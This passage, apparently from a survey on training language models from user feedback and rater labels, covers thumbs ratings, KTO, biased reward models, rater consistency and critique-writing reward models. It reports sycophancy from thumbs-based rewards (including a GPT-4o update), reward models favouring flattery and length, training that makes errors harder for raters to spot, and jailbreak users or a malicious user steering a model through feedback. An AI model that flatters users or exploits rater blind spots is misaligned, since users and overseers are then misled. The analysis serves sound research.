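Liu and colleagues used the detector to pick 1,000 prompts from each source that had led to praise and 1,000 that had led to a complaint, and took another 1,000 from each at random. The prompts that drew praise were slightly more toxic in both sources. The researchers read examples and found users praising the model for going along with inadequate requests. Many of the praised prompts in LMSYS were jailbreaks, attempts to get round a model's safety training, and the users praised harmful answers to encourage more of them. A developer who reinforces every praised answer will therefore reinforce some harmful ones.

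Users seldom complained about refusals, which made up less than 3% of answers in every group. WildChat users were more likely to praise answers to creative requests. On a creativity scale from 0 to 1, prompts that led to praise averaged 0.55, compared with 0.24 for random prompts.

Many dissatisfied users give developers no feedback they can use. Sharma and colleagues interviewed sixteen people, eleven of them experienced with conversational models. When an answer disappointed them, they often repeated the request or started a new conversation. Often, too, they accepted the answer and fixed it by hand, which left the correction only in their own document. Some knew that an answer was wrong but couldn't explain why, and several of the inexperienced users didn't know they could give feedback.

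Totals of thumbs up and thumbs down can be badly misleading when satisfied and dissatisfied users respond at different rates. If 900 of 1,000 users like an answer, and 1% of the satisfied users and 10% of the dissatisfied ones click a thumb, the developer receives nine thumbs up and ten thumbs down.

It may also be unclear what a thumbs-up or thumbs-down refers to. When Frik and colleagues tested a feedback tool with thirteen eBay users, the participants disagreed about whether it was for feedback on the answer on the screen or on the whole feature.

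### Training on thumbs without pairs

A user normally sees one answer, so a thumb doesn't produce a preference label. In 2024, Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which trains a policy on single answers marked good or bad. The name refers to two psychologists who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further gain or loss matters less. Let

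$$r = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

measure how much more probable the answer $y$ has become than it was under the reference model. The reference point $z_0$ is an estimate of how far the policy has moved from that model on average. The losses are

$$\text{thumb up: } \lambda_{\text{up}}\big[1-\sigma(\beta(r-z_0))\big] \qquad \text{thumb down: } \lambda_{\text{down}}\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-r))\big]$$

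At the start of training, $r$ and $z_0$ are both zero. A thumbs up pushes $r$ above the reference point $z_0$, and a thumbs down pushes it below. The push weakens as $r$ moves away from $z_0$, and when $\beta(r-z_0)$ reaches 3 for a praised answer, the gradient is less than a fifth of its initial size. The weights $\lambda$ can offset an imbalance in the data. If 95% of ratings are thumbs up, each thumbs down needs nineteen times the weight of a thumbs up for the two groups to count equally.

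Reweighting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings doesn't replace comparing two answers to the same prompt. The topic and the user's mood can't explain why one answer won such a comparison, but they can explain the rating of a single answer. If 90% of ratings on birthday poems are thumbs-up, compared with 60% on news summaries, a reward model can predict ratings fairly well by recognising poems.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports problems with reward models that predicted users' thumbs up or down for a chat model in production. These reward models agreed closely with an ordinary preference reward model about which versions of the chat model were better. But the ratio of positive to negative labels differed so much between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a reward model could score an answer by the type of use instead of its quality. Users also tended to click a thumb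 after the final answer but not after a clarifying question, which taught the reward model to prefer long answers over clarifying questions. Many thumbs up came at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good-nights, which rewarded flattery. The developers concluded that these reward models were unsuitable for direct optimisation and used them only as additional scores when choosing among several answers.

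Other reactions have similar biases. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes live tests of models optimised for "Love" reactions. Two candidate models raised the rate of these reactions by 9.7% and 28%. The original rate was about 0.1%, so the larger gain was about 0.028 percentage points. The biggest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Users are unlikely to send a "Love" reaction for routine factual work, such as a correct summary of a council meeting.

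The best-known failure occurred in 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT excessively flattering. According to Frik and colleagues, OpenAI said one contributing factor was an additional reward signal based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This doesn't establish how much of the flattery came from those ratings.

*WildReward* (2026) reports better results from reward models that learned from users' reactions in real conversations, without preference pairs. They matched or beat conventional reward models on standard tests, and a version with 8 billion parameters outscored some with 70 billion. It did particularly well at recognising correct answers, perhaps because users complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong. However, the biases in *CharacterFlywheel* do most damage when a policy can learn to exploit them, which these tests don't measure because they use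 fixed answers.

### Does the content of a complaint help?

KTO uses only whether a reaction was positive or negative. A message like "eighteen months, not three years" also contains a correction, and Liu and colleagues tested whether this extra content is useful. From each source, they took 1,000 exchanges in which the detector had found a complaint. They had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers to each original prompt, one when given only the prompt and one when also given the first answer and the complaint.

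A reward model then compared the answers, with either the complaint or only the original prompt in its input. The table shows how often it preferred the first answer named in each row.

| Comparison | LMSYS, complaint seen | LMSYS, not seen | WildChat, complaint seen | WildChat, not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch against the original | 81% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| With the complaint against the original | 89% | 61% | 84% | 46% |
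| With the complaint against from scratch | 48% | 19% | 44% | 9% |

The drop from 48% to 19% suggests that the result in the last row comes from the evaluator failing to recognise what the user wanted, rather than from complaints being useless. If a user complains that a summary should have been one sentence long, a reward model that sees only "summarise this story" will probably still prefer the fuller version. The 19% therefore mostly reflects how far the complaint changed the task.

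The 48% can't have the same explanation, because the evaluator was given the complaint and still didn't rate the answer that took account of it higher. One likely reason is that GPT-4o-mini was much stronger than the models that wrote the original answers, most of which, in LMSYS, came from Vicuna-13B. A stronger model writing a new answer may avoid the fault even if the prompt doesn't mention it. The prompt also included the first answer, so the revised answer may have picked up its other weaknesses. Given the detector's error rate, many of the supposed complaints probably weren't complaints. The reward model may also have been poor at checking whether an answer dealt with the complaint. The experiment can't separate these causes.

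Don-Yehiya and colleagues designed their experiments partly as a reply to this result. In addition to the planted errors, they tested 1,000 complaints from real conversations. Gemini 3 Flash's revisions resolved the complaint in 70% of cases when the model hadn't seen it and in 89% when it had. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 26% and 53%. For the cases where only the revision written with the complaint resolved it, the researchers asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which of the two revisions was better, without showing it the complaint. It chose the successful revision 34% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash had written both, and 54% of the time when Qwen3-8B had.

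This is good evidence that an evaluator can miss what a complaint contributed, but the exact rates are doubtful. A model decided whether each complaint had been resolved. Its decisions agreed well with people's on planted errors (kappa 0.81) but poorly on real complaints (0.24).

### Fine-tuning on answers to complaints

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, using 20,000 regenerated answers in each run. GPT-4 scored the results on MTBench, which has 80 fairly short questions, and on WildBench, whose questions come from real users and are about five times as long. The detector had classified every training prompt in the table as having drawn a complaint.

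| Model and source of prompts | MTBench, from scratch | MTBench, with the complaint | WildBench, from scratch | WildBench, with the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the content of the complaint helped in three of the four MTBench comparisons and hurt in all four on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, and that a model trained to guess unstated wishes follows such requests less closely. This could happen if, as in the vegan pasta example, a model learns one user's taste as a general rule and answers a plain request for pasta with a vegan recipe. They didn't filter out complaints that reflected one user's taste.

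A test with KTO used only whether feedback was positive or negative, encouraging answers that drew praise and discouraging those that drew complaints. This left Vicuna almost unchanged on MTBench and lowered its WildBench score from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS data and to 24.3 with WildChat data. Mistral improved, but usually much less than it did with the regenerated answers. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of what users' comments said, because KTO learned only from the old models' answers, while the other methods trained the models to imitate GPT-4o-mini's.

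### Learning from the next message

Newer work uses the complaint to find which words of the original answer to change. For Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, the policy doesn't have to write a second answer. It rereads its first one with the user's next message added to the prompt. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave token $i$ when it wrote the answer, and $p_i'$ is the probability it gives the same token after seeing the message, the token's advantage is

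$$A_i = \log p_i' - \log p_i$$

Suppose the policy gave "three" a probability of 60% when it wrote "three years", and gives it 5% after reading the user's reply, "It closes for eighteen months". The advantage of "three" is then −2.5, so training makes it less probable. The sentence about the roof is about as probable as before, so its advantage is near zero. GRPO would give that sentence the same advantage as the mistake. If the user had changed the subject and asked for 27 times 4, every advantage would be close to zero. No one has to classify the message as praise or complaint before training.

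The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 50,000 exchanges from WildFeedback, a set of conversations that contain signs of feedback. In a separate run, they trained it on the same number of exchanges from a random sample of WildChat.

| Test | Before training | WildFeedback | Random WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
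| Arena Hard v2, mathematics and code | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena Hard v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small, but they come from the feedback of ordinary users who weren't trying to train a model. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval (from 37.9 to 46.1), but its score in mathematics and code fell from 9.0 to 7.8. Copying the logged answers can't explain its gain, because fine-tuning Qwen3-4B directly on them halved its AlpacaEval score to 18.9. Those answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and some were worse than what Qwen3-4B could already write.

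The method also adapts a model quickly to one person. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, Qwen3-4B beat its original version more than 85% of the time. A malicious user could steer the model just as easily, and Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish harmful encouragement from legitimate feedback.

All this assumes that users know whether an answer is good. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) examined what happens when they don't, using small Qwen3 models that carried out tasks for simulated users. Every night, each model trained on the day's attempts that a judge had accepted. One type of judge was a separate model that saw the request and the user's reaction but never the result.

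An early version of this judge classified "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise. The second version still counted polite remarks as success, and three of the five models trained with it collapsed after the first night of training. A third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of five models trained with it stayed close to the level of models trained on true outcomes, but they then declined because clear verdicts were scarce.

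In customer-service tasks, the problem was different because customers couldn't see whether the model had done what they asked. The judge read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the model. A judge that reads reactions better can't fix this, because someone who hasn't read the story about the pool may sincerely thank the model for a summary with the wrong dates.

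### Getting users to say more

Developers can also change the interface so that users give more specific comments. Sharma and colleagues built a chat interface that lets users highlight a passage and comment on it, compare versions side by side, and open a panel of clarifying questions from the model. Twenty people each wrote one text with this interface and another with ChatGPT.

With the new interface, 91% of participants' feedback messages were actionable, compared with 66% with ChatGPT. They were also longer, averaging 585 characters compared with 242. But they weren't significantly clearer, and participants still wrote things like "Need one more version". Participants also didn't rate the finished texts significantly higher, and nine of the twenty felt the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them.

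The study's participants had to spend at least twenty minutes on each text, and the tasks drew on personal experience that the model could learn about only from them. Most people who want a summary of a news story won't make that effort. Frik and colleagues found that a short list of preset reasons beside a text box worked well for such users. Their participants preferred the thumbs to a five-star scale, which some found too finely graded. Many learned from a label such as "Give feedback" that they could do more than vote. Most didn't realise that they could select several reasons, so a user who found an answer inaccurate and too long might report only one fault.

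## What changes when raters are not experts

Paid raters, like users, may approve a summary with the wrong dates if they haven't read the story it summarizes. Developers call raters experts either because they know the subject, as a doctor does when judging medical answers, or because they have learned the developer's guidelines and practised applying them. Raters with neither advantage can still produce useful data if they make different mistakes. If they all make the same mistake, hiring more of them makes the data look more reliable without making it more accurate.

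### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Suppose each rater picks the better of two summaries 70% of the time, and that raters err independently. The majority of an odd number $n$ of them is right with probability

$$\sum_{k>n/2}\binom{n}{k}\,0.7^{k}\,0.3^{\,n-k}$$

Raters in another group are also right 70% of the time, but they all favour longer summaries. Each rater always picks the better summary when it is the longer one, as it is in half the pairs, but only 40% of the time when it is the shorter one.

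| Raters voting on each pair | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared taste for length | The same, when the better summary is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 68% | 35% |
| 5 | 84% | 66% | 32% |
| 9 | 90% | 63% | 27% |
| 25 | 98% | 58% | 15% |

Extra votes remove random errors, but they make the majority more likely to choose the longer answer when raters favour length. Two raters with independent errors agree on 58% of pairs, while two who favour length agree on 76%, so a developer who hired the group with higher agreement would get the one biased towards length.

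Even when each pair gets only one label, the reward model combines evidence from many pairs, so raters' random errors mostly narrow the gaps between its scores. More labels make those scores more precise. But if raters share a preference for longer answers, the model learns to score longer answers higher.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) measured the effect of random errors by simulating raters who picked the better answer with probability $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is how much higher that answer's true reward is. When the difference is one point, a rater with $\beta=0.5$ picks the better answer 62% of the time, and one with $\beta=10$ almost always does. The researchers trained reward models on 40,000 labels at each of six values of $\beta$. Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but models trained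 as ordinary classifiers lost less accuracy as errors became more common. A developer with careless raters can therefore reduce the effect of their errors through the choice of training method. However, the simulated raters did not favor long or flattering answers, so the experiment does not show whether either method can resist a bias that raters share.

Model judges can share errors too. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) had several language models decide whether summaries were supported by the articles they came from. The models matched the human labels on 70–74% of the summaries. If two models each matched 72% and erred independently, they would agree with each other about 60% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed 89% of the time, which means that both disagreed with the human label on more than a fifth of the summaries. Some of those labels may be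 wrong, since the human raters agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Either way, a second model's judgment adds little to the first model's judgment.

A reward model's scores may not show where raters disagreed. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) compared pairs of responses on which annotators agreed with pairs on which they didn't, and found that reward models separated the two responses by similar margins in both cases. This was true even of models trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority's. A policy trained on these scores can therefore get a clearly higher reward for one response even when raters disagreed about which was better.

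### The same answers before trained and untrained raters

In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) had two groups judge 209 pairs of answers from Baichuan2-13B, a 2023 model. The experts were highly educated in-house annotators who had gone through several rounds of training. The external group came from the general public. For each pair, raters chose the better answer or called a tie.

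The experts and the untrained raters gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%, or about nine pairs. On the remaining quarter, one group saw a difference and the other declared a tie. Yan and colleagues don't report which group declared more ties, so the untrained raters may have missed real differences, or the experts may have found trivial ones. They also don't report how often two experts agreed. In an earlier example, experts comparing research reports agreed with each other on only 71.4% of pairs, so 70% agreement between experts and untrained raters is not in itself evidence that training made a difference.

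Yan and colleagues then gave 85 items to an AI rater built mainly on GPT-4. Staff had picked these items with a deliberate bias towards ones on which the two human groups disagreed. The AI rater matched the experts on 64% of them and the external group on 44%. (The two rates add up to more than 100%, so the experts and the public must have agreed on at least a few of the 85.)

The paper's main text compares this 64% with the 70% from the full set, as though the AI rater matched the experts less well than the external raters did. The two figures aren't comparable, because the selection loaded the AI rater's test with pairs on which the external raters had disagreed with the experts. The selection also prevents any estimate of how well the AI rater would do on ordinary pairs. For example, with 30% of pairs in dispute, an AI rater that matched the experts on 64% of those and 90% of the rest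 would match them on 82% overall, well above the external raters' 70%.

On this selection, the AI rater, GPT-4, agreed with the experts more often than with the public. This may be because the experts were right more often, or because they and GPT-4 shared a preference, such as one for thorough answers.

To measure how much raters' expertise helps in training, researchers would have to train one reward model on expert labels and another on lay labels of the same pairs, and 209 pairs are too few for that. Gehrmann's survey of the field provides less direct evidence. It reports that by 2025 reward models and automatic metrics already outperformed non-expert raters in many cases, and that only the highest-quality labels could improve them further. If so, more lay labels on whether an answer is correct would add mostly noise.

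Gehrmann also cites work by Wen and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning may produce errors that people find increasingly hard to detect. Approval can then rise without any gain in accuracy. Suppose half of a policy's summaries are accurate, and raters approve all of those plus any inaccurate ones whose errors they miss. If they catch 60% of the inaccurate summaries, they approve 70% of all summaries. If training makes the errors less conspicuous, so that raters catch only 30%, approval rises to 85% although half the summaries are still wrong. A summary with an unnoticed error gets the same reward as a correct one, so training doesn't tend to remove the error.

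### Raters without a settled opinion

Both expert and lay raters may also answer questions on which they have no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is common in preference data. They draw on sixty years of survey research in which people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart.

In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of model answers, researchers found 44 cases where one person had scored the identical prompt and answer at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The average gap was 35 points. One annotator gave a model's reply to "Hello" a score of 10, then 50, then 100. The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to people having no real preference, and 14 to preferences formed on the spot. Another person gave the same neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model scores of 87 and 54, and may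 have seen it as balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, wording sometimes made a large difference. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a request for much the same thing in different technical terms. The two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 such comparisons. But the comparisons came from only three pairs of prompts, and a single researcher judged the prompts in each pair equivalent.

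If such inconsistency were random, it would average out. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that it isn't. They sorted the PluriHarms raters by an inconsistency ratio, which for rater $a$ and harm theme $t$ (such as privacy or self-harm) is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{a,t}}{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_a^{\text{rand}}(t)\big]}$$

The consistency measure divides the variance of a rater's scores within a theme by the variance expected if the theme's prompts were a random selection from everything that person rated. The more consistent half of the raters scored content as 13.2 points more harmful on average. Filtering out the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict, harmful or not, on 18.6% of prompts.

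The ratio measures how widely a person's scores spread within a theme, not whether they change their mind. Someone who scores every privacy prompt between 80 and 90 gets a lower ratio than someone who gives 5 to a question about deleting old photos and 95 to a guide to stalking, though the second person may well be the more careful rater. The filter could therefore remove discerning raters as well as careless ones.

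A changed verdict is not necessarily a better one. In a simulation with five raters per prompt, the majority verdict changed on 17 prompts when all five came from the consistent half of the raters, and on 11 when all five came from the inconsistent half. Restricting the pool in any way will change some verdicts that were already close. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters would improve a reward model.

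Education, income, age and politics explained almost none of the variation in consistency among the study's 97 raters. The study didn't test knowledge of a subject, but its results suggest that requiring a university degree would not give developers steadier ratings of harm.

### When lay raters are the right judges

To count every disagreement with experts as an error is to assume that the experts set the standard. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. Under the extension model, raters apply the developer's own judgement to cases that the developer has no time to consider. Under the evidence model, they supply evidence about facts, whether about the world or about what a community thinks. Under the authority model, a group of raters represents the population and so has some right to decide how the system should behave.

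The right choice of raters depends on their role. A developer who wants raters to extend its own judgement should choose people likely to decide as it would, and may overrule them freely. Evidence about whether the pool will close for eighteen months or three years should come from people in a position to know. Evidence about whether readers find a summary too curt can come from anyone, as long as the group resembles the readers. If the raters are meant to have the authority to decide, they must be randomly selected and representative, because their right to decide depends on it.

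The raters' role also determines how a developer should treat disagreement. If raters are supplying evidence about facts, the developer can reasonably check whether they agree and settle differences by majority vote. But a faithful record of the range of views in a population includes the disagreement, so a poll of community standards should report what percentage of people find an answer offensive.

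On this view, the external raters in the experiment by Yan and colleagues may not have been wrong. The experts had learned the company's way of judging, so their labels partly reflected the company's judgement. If the aim was to learn which answers the public prefers, the public's verdicts were the better data.

Coyne sets conditions on this defence of lay raters. He argues that it is implausible that a single annotator has any authority just from holding the job. At most, a representative group has authority, and only if the developer has agreed to be bound by it. People who sign up to a website for paid tasks are not a random sample. No theory of authority seems necessary when people judge whether their own needs were met. A swimmer who wants to know when the pool reopens can judge better than an editor whether she could find that out from a summary.

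The three very different scores that one annotator gave the reply to "Hello" also limit the defence, because a poll can only record opinions that people hold. Lay raters may interpret the question differently from one another, too. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. Even if each rated with perfect consistency, the average of their scores would measure neither quality.

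Coyne recommends splitting a judgement into parts and choosing raters for each part. For the pool story, someone who has read the article could check the facts, and ordinary readers could compare the tone and length. The wording of the question should match the rater's role. Asking which answer best fits company policy invites raters to judge as the company would, whereas asking whether the system should be able to produce an answer at all invites them to decide for themselves.

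### Comments ask for more knowledge than rankings

Raters who don't know the answer are more likely to guess right when they rank two summaries than when they have to write the correct figure. Suppose that raters know how long the pool will be closed in 40% of cases and guess in the rest. They will rank an accurate summary above an inaccurate one $0.4+0.6\times 0.5$, or 70%, of the time. If they have to name the correct length out of eight possible ones, they will be right $0.4+0.6/8$, or 47.5%, of the time.

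Wrong comments are easier to detect than wrong rankings because raters who are wrong tend to give different answers. If two out of three independent raters name the same length, that length is correct 80% of the time, about as often as the majority in a vote of three on a ranking (78%). But on 43% of the items no two raters agree, and three comments cost much more than three rankings. A shared misconception would also make wrong comments harder to detect. If everyone who doesn't know assumes that a roof takes one year, that figure will win 65% of the votes among three raters.

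A wrong comment can also do more harm than a wrong label, because the model may be trained on a refinement based on that comment. Raters who write comments must be able to explain what is wrong. Some of the users Sharma and colleagues interviewed knew an answer was wrong but couldn't say why, though they could have ranked it below a better one.

Expertise matters more for comments than for rankings when the comment has to correct facts or reasoning, although raters who are unsure can decline to comment, while most comparison tasks require a choice. Expertise may be a handicap when the comment reports how an answer struck an ordinary reader. A lay reader is the best source for a comment such as "I don't understand the second sentence", which an expert who finds the sentence clear may be unable to write.

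### Clearer instructions and hidden tests

Experts can disagree often until they know what to look for. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a benchmark of reward models that judge answers about images, used subject experts recruited at $250 an hour. Rewriting their instructions raised the share of answers on which they agreed unanimously about correctness from 61% to 75%, and the share of comparisons without disagreement from 63% to 75%. Better instructions can't supply knowledge that raters lack, and instructions can also raise agreement by creating a shared bias, as a rule to prefer the longer answer would.

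Developers look for careless raters by hiding questions with known answers among the ordinary ones. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of hidden question on 90 people recruited online. Each person saw nine pairs of answers and had to pick the safer answer in each. Two of the pairs were test questions, and people could earn a bonus of half the base pay by getting both right. Half the people got test questions that looked like all the others. The rest got the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which answer to select.

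People who passed the ordinary-looking questions were right on 92.2% of the remaining pairs, compared with 81.1% for people who failed them. With the obvious instructions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The obvious instructions may have separated the groups less well because someone can pass by skimming for instructions without reading the answers.

The experiment shows that test questions can identify less accurate raters. It doesn't show that a bonus makes raters more careful, because everyone in it could earn one. Dropping the raters who fail may bring only a modest gain. If a fifth of raters failed, dropping them would raise average accuracy from 90.0% to 92.2%. Two questions are also a weak test, because someone who answers at random will pass both a quarter of the time. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend a few tens of test questions, or up to a hundred.

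The test for raters used pairs on which a reward model was almost certain of the answer. Choosing pairs this way takes little effort and selects ones with clear answers, but raters then pass by agreeing with the reward model. If the model has learned to favour long answers, some of its most confident predictions may reflect that bias, and the test would screen out raters who don't share it.

### Audits, repeated items and bonuses

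Another way to check raters is to have an expert label some of the same pairs. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculate how many checks this takes. In their model, a rater pays attention to a fraction $\eta$ of the pairs and tosses a coin on the rest. The probability that the rater agrees with the expert is

$$\frac{1+\bar c\,\eta}{2}$$

where $\bar c$ is close to 1 if nearly everyone prefers the same answer in each pair, and close to 0 if opinions are evenly divided. Disagreement with the expert may then reflect a different taste instead of carelessness. On three of four real datasets, even an ideal audit would need 100 to 500 checked labels per rater to be reasonably reliable. For a rater who labels 1,000 pairs a week, the developer might as well pay the expert to do the labelling.

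As an alternative, the developer can show the rater some pairs twice. The probability of giving the same label both times is

$$\frac{1+(1-\delta)\,\eta}{2}$$

where $\delta/2$ is the chance that an attentive rater changes their mind. Differences of taste between people no longer matter. Suppose a developer wants to distinguish a fully attentive rater from one who pays attention 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of error in each direction. If $\bar c$ is 0.3, the two raters agree with the expert on 65% and 62% of pairs, and telling them apart takes about 2,800 checks. If $\delta$ is 0.1, they agree with themselves on 95% and 86%, and about 110 repeated pairs are enough.

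The saving depends on attentive raters giving consistent answers. In the small experiment described earlier, people gave the same preference only 68% of the time when asked again three days later. If that rate is typical of attentive raters, the careless rater would agree with themselves on 64.4% of pairs, and the developer would need about 1,900 repeats.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least twenty other items in between. For a task of 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. Repeats expose raters who answer at random but not a bias that raters share, because a rater who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent.

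Having measured a rater's quality, the developer can pay for it. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare a fixed bonus for passing a test with pay that rises in proportion to the share of checks passed. They ask how far each falls short of an ideal in which the developer can see the rater's effort directly. With $n$ checks, each carrying Fisher information $\mathcal I$ about the rater's attention, the shortfall is of the order of

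$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\mathcal I\,n\log n}}\ \text{ for a fixed bonus} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{\mathcal I\,n}\ \text{ for proportional pay}$$

Going from 10 checks to 1,000 would therefore divide the shortfall by about 17 with a fixed bonus and by 100 with proportional pay. The shortfall shrinks more slowly with a fixed bonus because, as the test becomes more reliable, a rater can lower their effort to just above the pass mark and still expect the bonus. Even so, Liu, Cai and colleagues see a practical advantage in the fixed bonus, since a pass mark gives the developer clearer control over the minimum effort.

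These results are theoretical, and they assume that raters can choose the quality of their ratings. A bonus may persuade someone to read the article about the pool, but it won't help them judge a proof they can't follow.

### Experts for disputed items, and critiques for raters

Developers can reserve experts for the items that need them. Suppose lay raters cost $0.75 per ranking and are independently right 70% of the time, while an expert is right 95% of the time and costs $6.25 per pair (a minute and a half at $250 an hour). If two lay raters judge every pair and the expert decides only when they differ, the labels are 89% accurate and cost $4.13 each on average. A majority vote of seven lay raters would be 87% accurate and cost $5.25.

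Sending disputed pairs to an expert works because independent raters often disagree when one of them is wrong. If the raters share a preference for longer summaries, fewer of their errors show up as disagreements. On pairs where the shorter summary is better, two of the length-favouring raters from the earlier example would both choose the longer one 36% of the time, and the expert would never see those pairs. Sending the expert a random sample of undisputed pairs as well would reveal the problem, but would give the expert more work.

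A developer can keep the lay rater and show them a critique written by a model. A sentence such as "Summary B gives a different closure time from the article" points the rater to a fault they can then check. This could help a lot where raters overlook faults. Xing's bound implies that a rater who gives a tenth of their full attention has to supply about eighty times as many labels as a fully attentive one to settle which answer is better.

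If every rater reads the same critique, their errors are no longer independent. Suppose a critique favours the better answer 85% of the time and raters always follow it. A single rater who would have been right 70% of the time is now right 85% of the time. But a majority vote of nine such raters is also right 85% of the time, down from 90% without the critique. The critique helps most when the developer can afford only one label per pair and when raters can verify its claims.

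Developers can measure how far raters rely on critiques by attaching false ones to some of the hidden test questions. A rater with the article open can reject a false claim about the pool's closure, but a lay rater usually can't reject one about a drug interaction and will tend to adopt the critic's error. Showing different raters critiques from different models would restore some independence to their ratings, but only if the models don't make the same mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 often did in Gehrmann's test.

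## Reward models that write their own critiques

A rater who reads the critique "Summary B gives a different closure time from the article" can check that claim before choosing a summary. A reward model can use the same critique as extra input, and it can also write the critique itself. This often improves the reward model's judgements, even without new judgements from people.

### What a critique can add

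A critique that a reward model derives from the prompt and the answer adds no information about what raters prefer, because its content comes only from that text, the model's weights and random sampling. Writing the critique can still help the model, much as working out a sum on paper helps a person.

A scalar reward model has to produce its score in one forward pass, a single run of the input through the network. To mark down answer B, it must find the length of the closure in both the article and the summary and compare them in that pass. A model that first writes "The article gives eighteen months, but the summary gives three years" can take these steps one at a time. If the prompt and answer take up 500 tokens and the critique 200, the critique adds about 40% to the arithmetic, but the network has to run about 200 more times in succession because it writes one token at a time.

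Writing a critique also lets a reward model use what it learned in pretraining. Scalar reward models usually lack the layer that predicts words. A model that keeps this layer can describe a fault even if few preference labels concerned faults of that kind.

A reward model can more easily learn how much weight to give a feature once the critique names it. In the earlier example where accurate summaries were always longer, a critique that states whether the figures match the article would make accuracy as easy to compute as length. The labels still couldn't distinguish between the two features, so the critique would make the right weights more likely but wouldn't guarantee them. If the critic misses an error, the reward model may rely on a critique that wrongly says the summary is accurate.

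### Feeding critiques to a scalar score

The simplest design leaves the writing to another model. Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, had language models write a critique $c$ of each answer and appended it to the answer. They trained a scalar reward model on the result with the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_+,c_+)-r(x,y_-,c_-)-m\big)$$

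where $y_+$ is the chosen answer, $y_-$ the rejected one and $m$ a margin for the strength of the preference. The baseline used the same 5,000 human labels and the same loss without the critiques.

Critiques from GPT-4 Turbo raised the average score on RewardBench by 16 percentage points for a reward model built on LLaMA 2 7B, and by 14 points for one built on a 35-billion-parameter base model. Critiques from the small LLaMA 2 7B Chat made the 7-billion-parameter reward model worse. A reward model built on Command R, which had already been trained on a lot of preference data, scored about one point higher with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques but lower with critiques from the other five language models tested.

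With GPT-4 Turbo's critiques, 5,000 preference pairs did better than 200,000 pairs without critiques. This is the basis for the paper's best-known claim, that one good critique is worth about 40 preference pairs, but each pair has two critiques, so the ratio per critique is 20. With critiques from Command R+, 5,000 pairs matched about 90,000 without critiques, or nine pairs per critique. The advantage shrank as the number of pairs grew, and at 200,000 pairs the models with and without Command R+ critiques had similar average scores, although critiques still helped on trick questions.

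This doesn't mean that the reward model learned 40 times as much from each label, because it also had GPT-4 Turbo's critique of every test answer it scored. To check whether a critic alone could do as well, Ye and colleagues asked Command R+ to grade each test answer from 0 to 10. On reasoning questions, it gave the better answer a higher grade only 7% of the time, or 37% when it wrote a critique first. Guessing would be right half the time, so most of these failures must have been ties, which counted as wrong. The test is therefore a poor measure of how often Command R+ could have picked the better answer if asked to choose.

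In Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, the reward model writes the critiques itself, so it needs no second model once training is over. Training has three steps. The model first learns to imitate critiques written by Llama 3.1 405B. It then writes its own critiques $\hat c$ of all the training answers. Finally, a new scoring layer and the rest of the model train together on the loss

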